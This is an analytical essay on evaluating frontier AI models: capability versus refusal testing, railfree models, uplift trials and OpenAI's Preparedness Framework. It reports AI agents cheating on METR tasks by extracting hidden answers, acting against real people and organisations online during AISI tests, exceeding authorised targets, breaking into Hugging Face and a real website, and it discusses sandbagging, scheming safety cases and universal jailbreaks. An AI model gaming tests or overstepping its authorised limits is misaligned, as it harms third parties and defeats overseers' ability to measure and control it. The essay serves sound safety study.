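Suppose that testers try k ways of getting the best out of a model and obtain scores s₁ to s_k. The best of these can't exceed the highest score that any method would produce:

max(s₁, …, s_k) ≤ true capability

An attacker may find a better method than any of these. OpenAI says that further prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs and different supporting software could bring out more capability. An attacker can also work alongside the model. If the model fails a ten-step task at the fourth step because of poor judgement, a person who corrects that one decision may get the whole task done.

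This makes it hard to rule out a capability with a test. OpenAI placed Sol below its highest cybersecurity level partly because Sol failed to complete an attack on well-protected software. The test's campaigns ran for days and used a great deal of computing power. But Sol did turn one flaw into a controlled step towards an attack, where GPT-5.5 had only crashed the program. Failure in such a test is good evidence of what attackers with similar resources could not do with the model, but weaker evidence about attackers with more.

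The inequality also assumes that the scores are genuine. METR (2026), which measures how well AI agents carry out long tasks, had access to both the final and railfree versions of Sol. It tried to estimate Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol repeatedly cheated, for example by extracting hidden information about the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with Sol than with any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

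| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond METR's reliable range |

Counting cheating as failure may underestimate a model's capability, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly, but counting it as success gives credit for work the model didn't do. METR considered none of the estimates reliable. Based on the general trend and other scores OpenAI had shared, it concluded that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models. A version without refusals couldn't solve this scoring problem, because Sol was already willing to attempt the tasks.

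### Access, security and the July 2026 incident

Outside testers depend heavily on the developer. Only OpenAI could provide a railfree version of Sol, and METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve its published report. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions based on confidential information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

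Testers can protect some of their independence by agreeing on terms beforehand. SecureBio follows principles that extend a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. It took OpenAI's advice on how to get the best performance from Sol but kept control of its methods. More time would also help, since a week with GPT-5.5 left SecureBio little room to develop better tools or work around refusals.

The developer also has to protect the helpful-only model from theft, because a thief wouldn't need to remove its refusals. METR used Sol through OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI didn't have to hand over the parameters. This arrangement lowers the risk of theft, but it prevents testers from examining or retraining the model themselves.

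In July 2026, AISI ran one cybersecurity exercise 122 times with several models. To measure their full ability, it switched off the developers' cyber filters and allowed access to the open internet. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 10 runs in which agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs and two in one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected it. AISI contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it and has found no resulting harm. Faulty instructions had made the task look impossible in some runs, but agents also misbehaved in runs with sound instructions. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access when models were weaker, and admits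 that it didn't reconsider quickly enough.

The models did not need to escape, because AISI had given them the access. In a separate case that OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August, Irregular had meant to keep its tests offline, but a configuration mistake connected them to the internet and a model broke into a real website. OpenAI is now reviewing when outside testers should get internet access or lowered safeguards, and how they should monitor and stop a test.

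Isolation makes such tests safer but can make them less informative. An agent that can't download ordinary tools may fail a task that a real attacker's agent would complete. AISI plans to monitor tests as they run and to restrict internet access more precisely, so that agents can still get what they need.

Newer models may be better at staying within their instructions. In an OpenAI test using difficult or impossible tasks, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But this was a single test designed by OpenAI, and AISI recorded unauthorised actions by Astra in a separate study of simulated attacks. Helpful-only training can also change behaviour other than refusals, so a version without refusals may be less restrained than the public one. AISI advises that containment should not depend on the model staying within its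 limits.

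## The case for measuring capability first, and its limits

Testing a model without its refusals is expensive, requires a version of the model that would be dangerous if stolen, and has led agents to act against real targets. The argument for doing it anyway, before testing the refusals, has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Attackers can bypass a model's refusals, or remove them if they have its parameters.
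2. A refusal test covers only the requests and attacks that the testers tried.
3. A model adds to serious harm only if it is capable of giving useful help.
4. Therefore a model's capability determines how much depends on its refusals.

The AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, and Hossain and colleagues removed the refusals from every open-weight model they tried. A developer that reports only refusals can therefore leave out most of what matters for judging a model's risk. Bowen and colleagues point out that Google described Gemini 1.5 as refusing more often than its predecessors, but gave no refusal rates and listed no tests of a version without refusals. Google also let customers fine-tune the model with no restrictions on the training data, so a customer could easily have trained the refusals away.

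Whether a model's help is useful depends on who receives it. CSIS calls a capability dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". In August 2026, researchers used AI models to generate thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. The project needed expert staff, specially trained models and extensive laboratory work. Such models could greatly help a well-equipped laboratory but would help a beginner very little.

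In its simplest form, the argument is a multiplication:

expected harm = b × h

The expected harm is b × h, where b is the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards and h is the harm to expect if they do. Since b can't exceed 1, the expected harm can't exceed h, so a developer who knows that h is tiny has little reason to worry about b. Knowing that b is small is less reassuring, because if h is a million deaths, an error of one percentage point in b changes the expected harm by 10,000 deaths. No red team can measure b that precisely for attackers it has never encountered.

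Testers measure capability first because they need the result to know how well the safeguards must work. This order doesn't necessarily make capability more important. Once a model can contribute to serious harm, whether the developer can release it may depend on the results of the safeguard test.

In mid-2026, Anthropic measured its models' cybersecurity capabilities before choosing their safeguards. Claude Sonnet 5 was much less capable than Mythos 5, so Anthropic gave it safeguards similar to those of its earlier Opus models. Claude Opus 5 was more capable than those models but still behind Mythos 5, and Anthropic gave it almost the same safeguards as Fable 5. The one difference is that Opus 5 is allowed to search source code for vulnerabilities. It is still not allowed to search compiled programs, which is a more common technique among attackers. The capability tests helped Anthropic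 choose these rules, but only a separate test could show whether the safeguards enforced them.

### Four combinations

Bowen and colleagues argue that companies should report both measurements, because each changes the meaning of the other. They describe four possible combinations.

| Dangerous capability | Refusal of dangerous requests | Release through the company's servers | Release as open weights |
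|---|---|---|---|
| None found | Strong | Probably safe | Probably safe |
| None found | Weak | May be safe, but future models need better safeguards | May be safe, with the same warning |
| Found | Strong | May be safe with restrictions | Unsafe |
| Found | Weak | Unsafe until the safeguards improve | Unsafe |

The risk from an open-weight model depends almost entirely on its capability, because anyone can remove its refusals. If a model runs on the company's servers, the risk depends on its refusals, but only if it has hazardous capabilities.

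If a model is dangerous but refuses reliably, Bowen and colleagues recommend protecting the parameters from theft and not offering a fine-tuning service until its safeguards are highly reliable. They recommend improving the safeguards of a harmless model that refuses poorly before building a more capable one. A company that measured only capability would not know that those safeguards were weak.

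The scheme treats both measurements as yes-or-no questions, but both are matters of degree, so someone has to choose where "dangerous" and "strong" begin.

### A case study on models from 2024

Bowen and colleagues applied the scheme to the four models they had tested on WMDP's multiple-choice chemistry questions and on 39 dangerous open-ended requests. They worked out what would follow if 60% accuracy was already too dangerous, and if instead anything up to 80% was acceptable.

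| Model | Accuracy | Dangerous requests answered | If 60% is too dangerous | If up to 80% is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% | No release without stronger safeguards | Release possible, but refusals must improve for future models |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% | Restricted release on OpenAI's servers | Release possible |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% | Possibly safe even as open weights | Release possible |
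| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% | Possibly safe even as open weights | Release possible |

Moving the limit from 60% to 80% changes the verdict on both OpenAI models. Under the scheme, OpenAI would have to guard o1 closely at the 60% limit but could perhaps publish it at 80%. Bowen and colleagues chose the two limits as illustrations and don't argue for either. Setting a real limit would require evidence of how much harm someone could do with a model that scores 60%, which a multiple-choice test can't provide.

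With 39 requests, a rate of 10% to 15% means four to six answers. The standard error is about 5 percentage points, which is too large to rank the three more cautious models, but chance can't explain GPT-4o's higher rate. Calling the other three rates "strong" refusal is generous, because someone who asked ten such questions would get at least one answer on average, without a jailbreak. Bowen and colleagues say the figures are not definitive measurements.

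### Unable, or well guarded

A British defence standard defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model lacks the capability to cause the harm in question. In a control case, the developer accepts that the model may have the capability and argues that the safeguards will prevent misuse.

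Bowen and colleagues argue for reporting both measurements, even though one convincing case for safety is enough for a single release, because the tests also help developers plan. Refusal tests on a harmless model indicate whether the safeguards will be ready when a later model is dangerous. Capability tests on a well-guarded model indicate what would happen if its safeguards failed.

That reply is reasonable, but it concerns future decisions more than the safety of the present release. A better argument for testing capability first is that both inability cases and control cases need it. A developer can make an inability case without testing refusals at all, and even a control case requires some idea of the model's capability, because that determines how many safeguard failures are acceptable.

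Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had previously said that their models lacked dangerous biological capabilities. Between May and August 2025, all four said that their most powerful models might have them, and that safeguards now kept the risk down (Stein-Perlman, 2025, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*).

Stein-Perlman had already criticised the inability cases. OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. But o3 did well on one of its four biology tests and matched or beat human experts on the other three, and OpenAI didn't explain why this fell short of the danger level. Google DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests without human scores for comparison. Both companies may have been right about their models, but readers couldn't tell from the published scores.

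A control case has to cover theft of the model as well as misuse through the company's service. In August 2025, Stein-Perlman thought that Anthropic and OpenAI had published decent evidence on misuse, while Google DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing and xAI's claims were doubtful. He also found that the companies either did not claim to be secure against theft by criminal hackers or made claims he doubted. The safeguards have changed a good deal since then, but a control case still depends on much more than the refusal rate.

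### Turning red-teaming into a risk estimate

A red team may report that it needed 40 hours to break a system. A developer can't decide whether that is enough without knowing how much time attackers would spend and what they would gain. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) worked out a way to connect these quantities in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. Their team included researchers from the AI Security Institute and the AI safety group Redwood Research.

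The hypothetical developer already knows that its model could give meaningful help, so it can't make an inability case. Experts first write a representative set of harmful requests. Each member of a red team then tries to get the model to answer them, and the developer records how many requests each member gets answered and how much time they spend. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as useful as the helpful-only model's answer).

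The developer tests account bans separately. Red-teamers keep working when they would have been banned, but the developer adds to their total the time they would have needed to open a new account. Another team measures this time by trying to open accounts despite the identity checks. The developer then combines everyone's results and extends the trend to longer efforts.

For each situation, the yearly risk is

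R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts in a year, D is the expected damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after t days of work, and f(t) describes how long would-be attackers are prepared to keep going. The developer calculates R without the model and again with the guarded model. The difference is the risk that the release adds.

The safeguards enter through p(t). If an attacker makes Q requests a day, r requests take r/Q days on an unguarded model. If getting past the safeguards adds E(r) days, then

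p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

The attacker has the same chance of success as before, but reaches it later, and some attackers will have given up by then.

Suppose 20 people a year try to build a weapon. Each needs answers to 300 requests and makes 10 a day, and someone who gets all the answers has a 10% chance of success. Without safeguards, getting the answers takes 30 days. If half of the people would persist that long, there is one success a year (20 × 0.5 × 0.1). If safeguards add 60 days and only 5% of the people would persist for 90 days, there is one success every ten years. If somebody then publishes a universal jailbreak that takes two days to learn, the rate returns to almost one a year.

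A much weaker model that gave the same work only a 0.1% chance of success would lead to one success in a hundred years, even with no safeguards. It would be ten times safer than the guarded model.

Safeguards can fail after release, so the developer keeps the red team working and promises to fix problems within a month, or to restrict access if it can't. When Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak appearing suddenly, the risk took three months to cross the acceptable limit because attackers still needed time to do the work. They call the one-month period arbitrary, and it would be far too long for an attack that takes days. Their approach also works poorly when a few requests are enough to cause great harm.

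The researchers describe the calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. Nobody has good data on how many people would attempt such an attack or how long they would persist. Some of the model's assumptions are false, such as the assumption that attackers make a fixed number of requests a day, though a developer can choose cautious values. The model also covers only novices with less than $30,000. Specialists at the AI Security Institute often needed only hours to develop a jailbreak, so using their times would exaggerate what novices could do, unless a specialist's jailbreak became public.

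Even so, the calculation is more useful than a number of hours alone, because the developer has to state what the hours are supposed to achieve. Someone must also estimate p(t) for the model without safeguards before the calculation can begin.

### When no dangerous capability appears

Capability scores are lower bounds, so a low score can't prove that a model is harmless. Outside reviewers raised this problem with a safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that a model was unable to scheme, or covertly pursue its own goals. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) includes a counter-case, an attempt to build the best argument against the company's conclusion. In it, the reviewers objected that Google DeepMind had not proved that the model wasn't underperforming on purpose, that some tests covered too little, and that others gave less independent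 evidence than one would expect from their number.

Drawing on experience in safety-critical industries, the reviewers also argued more generally that tests of behaviour can't by themselves give enough assurance for a decision with very high stakes. A test records behaviour on particular tasks, but the company was claiming that an ability was absent. The reviewers were discussing scheming, but a developer that claims its model can't help with a virus faces the same difficulty.

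Bowen and colleagues recommend treating test scores as lower bounds on capability and leaving a safety margin. Suppose experts think a score of 80% would be dangerous, and better elicitation has added up to 15 points in the past. The developer should then strengthen safeguards when a model scores 65%. The right size for the margin is uncertain, because past gains don't limit future ones.

Refusal tests have the same weakness, since a better attacker may succeed where the testers failed. But a high capability score gives the developer a reason to add safeguards before anyone has found a way to misuse the model, while a successful jailbreak on its own shows only that someone can get answers, which may be worthless. Capability tests are therefore good at detecting danger early, but they are much worse at ruling it out, which is what an inability case requires.

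### Better on paper than in the laboratory

A test score can also make a model seem more dangerous than it is, because answering questions about a virus is different from growing one, and a beginner may not know what to ask or which answers to trust. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how LLM assistance affects beginners' work in a Massachusetts laboratory, using harmless materials.

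The study recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and had no safety classifiers switched on. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work alone on tasks that resemble the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group anyone was in.

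The main measure was whether someone completed the three central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

| Result | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

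The difference in the main result was not statistically significant (P = 0.759). The models seem to have helped somewhat with growing cells, where participants with access to the models succeeded about six days sooner. That group also got further on average, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After the trial, the researchers combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI would make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes both no effect and more than a doubling of the chance of success.

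The trial could easily have missed a useful effect. Its designers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but far fewer did, which left only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The participants were also beginners. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work, the models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate, since a skilled user with better tools might gain much more.

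Results are very different for work done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices difficult problems, with up to 13 hours allowed for some. The novices who could use models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval: 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores, they also beat the experts, who had the internet but no AI. Yet models working alone often did better than novices with models, which means many participants were not using the models as effectively as they could.

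According to CSIS, a study by the AI Security Institute got a similar result for written plans. Non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. If 10% would have succeeded without the model, about 34% would have succeeded with it. Both this study and Zhang's measured success on paper, and the laboratory trial suggests that much of that advantage disappears when beginners have to do the lab work themselves.

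These results partly vindicate OpenAI's judgement about o3. Its expert-level scores looked like evidence of danger, as Stein-Perlman argued, but novices in the laboratory trial, where o3 was one of the models, gained much less than the scores might suggest. The trial doesn't show what an expert could have done with o3.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that developers should measure uplift directly. They define it as a ratio:

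U = performance of people with the model / performance of people without it

A U of 1 means no uplift. If nobody can do the task without the model and somebody can with it, U is infinite. The researchers treat this as a warning that the model has made a new kind of attacker possible. They also recommend testing the model alone to find out whether the person contributes anything. A study that finds no significant effect shouldn't count as evidence of safety unless it can rule out an effect big enough to matter.

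They suggest a U of 5 as an example of such an effect. In the laboratory trial, U for the main result was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The trial therefore gives good evidence against a fivefold uplift for beginners using those models, but not against a twofold one. A ratio can mislead when the starting point is very low, since a rise from one success in a million attempts to five in a million is also a U of 5.

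The gap between test results and what happens in a laboratory is a good reason to improve capability measurements, but replacing them with refusal tests would widen the gap. Hong and colleagues had to test without the classifiers. With the classifiers on, they couldn't have told whether participants got little help because the models lacked ability or because the classifiers had blocked the answers.

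Uplift trials are too slow to use for every release. This one ended in August 2025, its results appeared in February 2026, and much stronger models have since replaced the ones it tested. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, and running a new trial when the predicted uplift is worrying. But these predictions could easily fail for a model with abilities that earlier models lacked.

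### Casual misuse and everyday harms

Many people who ask a model for dangerous help give up when it refuses. Suppose 1,000 people a year ask for help with a crime, and refusals deter 99% of them. That is an excellent result if the crime is petty fraud, but if it involves a weapon that could kill thousands, the remaining ten may be far too many, and they are likely to be the most determined. The value of a high refusal rate therefore depends on how much harm each remaining person could do with the model's help, which in turn depends on the model's capability.

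Refusals may also deter fewer people than developers hope. In Zhang's study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information with possible harmful uses, despite the models' safeguards. The participants were paid volunteers, some experienced at prompting, and a model might reasonably answer many of the questions. But they were novices in biology, the group that refusals are supposed to stop.

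The argument for testing capability first doesn't apply to many everyday harms. Any modern chatbot can write a cruel message or encourage someone to starve themselves, so a capability test would give every model the same result. In the formula b × h, h hardly varies between models, so differences in the product come from how the models behave.

Some harms need no scarce knowledge or skill, and Anthropic tests for these by examining the model's behaviour. For Claude Opus 5, it examined responses about child safety, suicide, eating disorders and elections, in single messages and longer conversations. One problem was that the model sometimes gave longer and more detailed answers than it should when someone asked how to make a risky activity safer. Testing a helpful-only version would not have revealed this, because the question was how the released model treats a vulnerable person. The claim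 that serious harm requires capability should therefore be limited to harms that need scarce knowledge or skill.

### When models outgrow the tests

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the top that it can no longer distinguish between them. When OpenAI released o3, it described one of its biology tests as reaching saturation. While testing Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic said it no longer considered the biology test LAB-Bench valid for ruling out danger. Stein-Perlman noticed that Anthropic didn't repeat this warning for Claude 4. According to *Section 2*, a secondary summary of Anthropic's assessment, Claude Mythos Preview had saturated many of the company's concrete tests by April 2026, so the company's conclusion that catastrophic risks remained low depended partly on judgement.

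Saturated capability tests weaken the argument that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability much more than the argument that its safeguards prevent misuse. If a model gets every question right, the test can't show how far its ability extends, but a red team can still try to break the safeguards. Anthropic's assessment of Opus 5 reflects a shift toward the second argument. It says that once the necessary protections are in place, "precisely determining whether the threshold has been crossed is less consequential".

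Anthropic says it isn't fully confident whether Opus 5 could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It assumes that the model could, because Opus 5 is more capable overall than older models that Anthropic already treated this way. It applies the corresponding safeguards and judges the remaining risk to be low but not negligible. At this level of capability, the quality of the safeguards matters more than a slightly higher score on a biology test.

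Capability still matters for more serious levels of harm. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 could not replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. This conclusion rests on the model's inability, and the automated tests could not settle it alone. Opus 5 scored about as well as Mythos 5, and slightly better on some tests, so Anthropic relied on other evidence that Mythos 5 was stronger.

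A model's capability can also keep rising after it crosses a threshold. In the example with 20 attackers, the safeguards reduced the expected number of successes to 0.1 a year. If a new model raised an attacker's chance of success from 10% to 20% and the safeguards still took 60 days to get past, the expected number would rise to 0.2, even though a test of the safeguards would give the same result for both models.

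## How companies and governments weigh capability against refusal

Developers publish frameworks for deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes an explicit rule about refusals, and the company's system card for GPT-5.6 shows how it applied the framework 15 months later. Governments have begun to ask for such documents and run their own tests, but companies still decide most releases themselves.

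Companies have also borrowed from each other. OpenAI writes one internal report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, and notes that this parallels Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI also drew partly on Meta's Frontier AI Framework for the criteria it uses to choose which risks to track.

### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI limits its framework to severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three kinds of capability and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk, and Critical if it could create a new kind of threat with no close precedent.

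| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a dangerous agent without human help when connected to equipment |
| Cybersecurity | Makes attacks much easier to scale up, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems by itself, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a general goal |
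| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research |

OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model with High capability. For a model with Critical capability, it also needs them during development, whether or not it plans a release.

For biology, OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021. Because this baseline is fixed, a model can't drop below the High threshold just because its competitors have caught up. The jailbreak severity scales are weaker in this respect because they compare a jailbreak with whatever else attackers can use at the time.

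### Which version OpenAI tests

OpenAI tests capability to estimate everything that the attackers in its threat model could get out of a model. It says it therefore uses the most capable settings, the best supporting software available, and a version of the model with "a negligible rate of safety-based refusals" on the tests. It may have to make that version specially for testing. How far the testers go depends on what access attackers will have. If OpenAI plans to publish the weights, for example, the testers should fine-tune the model.

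OpenAI did not fully follow this rule for GPT-5.6. It had to correct for refusals on the biology tacit-knowledge test, even though it had a railfree version of Sol, which SecureBio tested.

The framework has a related rule for sandbagging, which is when a model performs worse in tests than it would in real use. OpenAI must either find a way to overcome this or assume a conservative upper bound on the model's ability. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, looked for sandbagging in Sol. According to OpenAI, Sol's accuracy did not drop when Apollo gave it a reason to answer incorrectly. In another of Apollo's sandbagging tests, Sol was completely wrong about the test's purpose in about 70% of samples. These results are some evidence that Sol wasn't hiding its abilities, but a model that misunderstands a test may behave differently once it understands it.

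### Whether refusals can make up for capability

Under the framework, OpenAI can use a good refusal score only to help argue that a model with a high capability rating is safe enough to release, not to lower the rating.

OpenAI used to measure capability and refusal together by repeating its capability tests on the model with its safeguards in place, an approach it now calls "flawed". It doesn't explain the flaw, but an example makes it clear. Suppose the threshold is 60%, and a model without refusals answers 80% of the questions correctly. With safeguards on, it answers only 5% of the questions, is right about 80% of those, and scores 4%. That is far below the threshold, but someone with a good jailbreak could still get correct answers to 80% of the questions. The 4% score shows only how the safeguards deal with people who ask the test questions directly.

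OpenAI now examines the safeguards themselves. For every plausible way someone could use the model to cause severe harm, the company has to support at least one of three claims.

| Claim | Examples of safeguards | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers can't get at the capability | Refusal training, resistance to jailbreaks, removal of hazardous knowledge | What red teams achieve with given resources, jailbreaks found in earlier products, results of public bounties |
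| OpenAI will stop misuse before it does too much harm | Content filters, human investigators, bans | Precision and recall of the monitors, time taken to fix new jailbreaks, how easily red teams open new accounts |
| The people with access won't misuse it | Identity checks, limits on who can use the model, gradual release | Monitoring for abuse as more people get access |

OpenAI's examples of evidence don't include the refusal rate on plain requests. OpenAI says the lists are only illustrative, so it could still use that rate, but it clearly expects evidence from people who are trying to get around the model's safeguards. A model that refused nothing could also qualify if OpenAI gave it only to users it had good reason to trust.

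The first row mixes two kinds of protection. Unlike refusal training, removing hazardous knowledge should lower a model's capability score. If the removal works, the model may not reach the threshold, in which case OpenAI would not have to add further safeguards.

### Who decides, and by what standard

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reads the reports on capabilities and safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or recommend stronger ones or different release conditions. The company's leadership makes the final decision and can act without the group. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

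Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, safeguards pass if they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but OpenAI doesn't put a number on this. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says the new version is clearer than the previous one about how tests and safeguards fit together. Its main complaint about the safeguards is that OpenAI generally doesn't state how sure it must be that they work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

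A single numerical threshold might not work well. If OpenAI required a red team to fail for 100 hours, better attack software could make that figure meaningless within months, and the right figure would differ between biology and cybersecurity. But OpenAI could state the level of risk it is willing to accept and let the evidence needed to show that a model meets it change over time, as in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues. Without a stated level, outsiders can't tell whether the company held two models to the same standard.

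OpenAI can also relax its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm this rigorously and judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

The argument for this exception is that strict safeguards on one model prevent little harm if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But standards could fall step by step. If a competitor's safeguards are weak, OpenAI could weaken its own until they are only slightly better, and each company could then cite the other's safeguards to justify its own. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

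### How GPT-5.6 became a High model

GPT-5.6 was the first model family whose smaller, faster models OpenAI rated High. OpenAI set its four biology thresholds by testing human experts.

| Test | Threshold | Basis for the threshold | Best GPT-5.6 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed virology experiments | 31% | Roughly the 80th percentile of 36 virologists | 55.5% (Sol) |
| Mistakes in common published procedures | 54% | 80th percentile of 19 scientists | 43.5% (Sol) |
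| Tacit knowledge | 80% | Experts' most common answers | 84.1% (Terra, refusals counted as correct) |
| Mistakes in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 80th percentile of 12 scientists | 48.0% (Sol) |

The test on unpublished procedures is probably the hardest to pass from memory alone. Scientists wrote out 52 procedures they had used themselves, changed several steps in any that came from a publication, and wrote three questions about each. But only two or three of the 12 scientists who took the test can have scored at or above the threshold, so 12 other scientists might have produced a noticeably different threshold.

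All four thresholds depend on how experts perform, although the High level in biology is about helping novices. OpenAI reasons that novices mostly lack practical laboratory and troubleshooting skills, so a model with this knowledge might supply it. But in the Massachusetts laboratory trial, novices who used earlier models didn't complete more of the central tasks than those who used only the internet. OpenAI calls the rating precautionary and says further laboratory studies may change it. Anthropic likewise applied the safeguards to Claude Opus 5 without being sure that the model needed them.

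OpenAI also used three tests of protein and DNA design to check whether the models had reached Critical in biology. In one, the model had to design DNA sequences that would bind strongly to 11 proteins that control genes. OpenAI compared the model's designs with those of a freely available program, and would have been concerned if the model had beaten the program 90% of the time. Sol scored below the thresholds on all three tests.

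OpenAI tested cybersecurity capability with 63 hacking challenges that an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, had seldom solved even with a lot of computing power. Sol scored 96.7%, and all three models exceeded the High threshold. Sol stayed below Critical because, in much more realistic tests, it failed to complete an attack on well-defended software. It failed mainly because it was poor at judging which flaws deserved more work.

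The security company Irregular got similar results when it tested Sol on current commercial software and hardware. Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges and none of the nine hardest. But it found serious flaws that nobody had reported, including one that let users of a popular database system change or delete data they should only have been able to read. GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe of these flaws.

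OpenAI did not repeat the test of well-defended software on Terra and Luna. It reasoned that they are smaller than Sol and did worse on other tests, so they must also be below Critical. This is sensible as long as better elicitation wouldn't make either model more capable than Sol.

### From the rating to the release

OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse and strong protection against theft for models it rates High in biology. For models rated High in cybersecurity, it must also protect against harmful actions by the model itself before using it widely inside the company. Its measures against theft include strict limits on access to the model's parameters, approval by several people for changes to critical systems, and round-the-clock security staff.

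OpenAI accepted slightly weaker trained refusals in GPT-5.6 than before, in effect relying more on its filters to block dangerous answers. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe responses to 3.9% of the most severe biology requests, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so for 5.7%. But GPT-5.4 also refused 30.4% of harmless biology requests, while Sol refused only 1.1%.

The AI Security Institute's universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 did not stop the release either. An attacker using the best jailbreak from OpenAI's automated search would have lost little capability. With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0% of the CyberGym tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the loss in capability, or "jailbreak tax", was less than 1%.

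OpenAI justified releasing GPT-5.6 partly by what it thought attackers still couldn't do. It considered three catastrophic attacks: a break-in to industrial control systems, a self-spreading attack on widely used software, and a theft of billions of dollars from international banks. It concluded that groups wanting to carry these out lack skills, money and equipment that the model would not necessarily supply, especially against well-defended targets. It therefore designed the safeguards both to guard against these attacks and to stop moderately skilled people from attacking large numbers of poorly defended systems.

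It also argued that defenders would gain more than attackers from broad access, because the models were better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. That may be a good reason to release a model, but the framework doesn't list the benefits of a release among the grounds for deciding whether safeguards are sufficient. The argument could also stop applying quickly, since OpenAI expects the defenders' advantage to shrink as models get better at attacking.

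The decision depended on estimates of what attackers lack, how quickly OpenAI would notice them, and how much defenders would benefit. A refusal score could not have settled any of these. The capability tests helped with the first, but someone still had to judge how a test result would carry over to a real attack.

### The first Critical model

The rule that testers should use a model without refusals creates a danger. In July 2026, during an internal test, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI says all of them had reduced refusals in cybersecurity "for evaluation purposes".

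The test was meant to measure capability roughly as OpenAI's 2025 framework recommends. The framework requires safeguards against a model's own harmful actions when OpenAI uses a model with High cybersecurity capability widely inside the company. But it has no separate rule for containing a capability test, even though the tested version may be less restrained than the public one.

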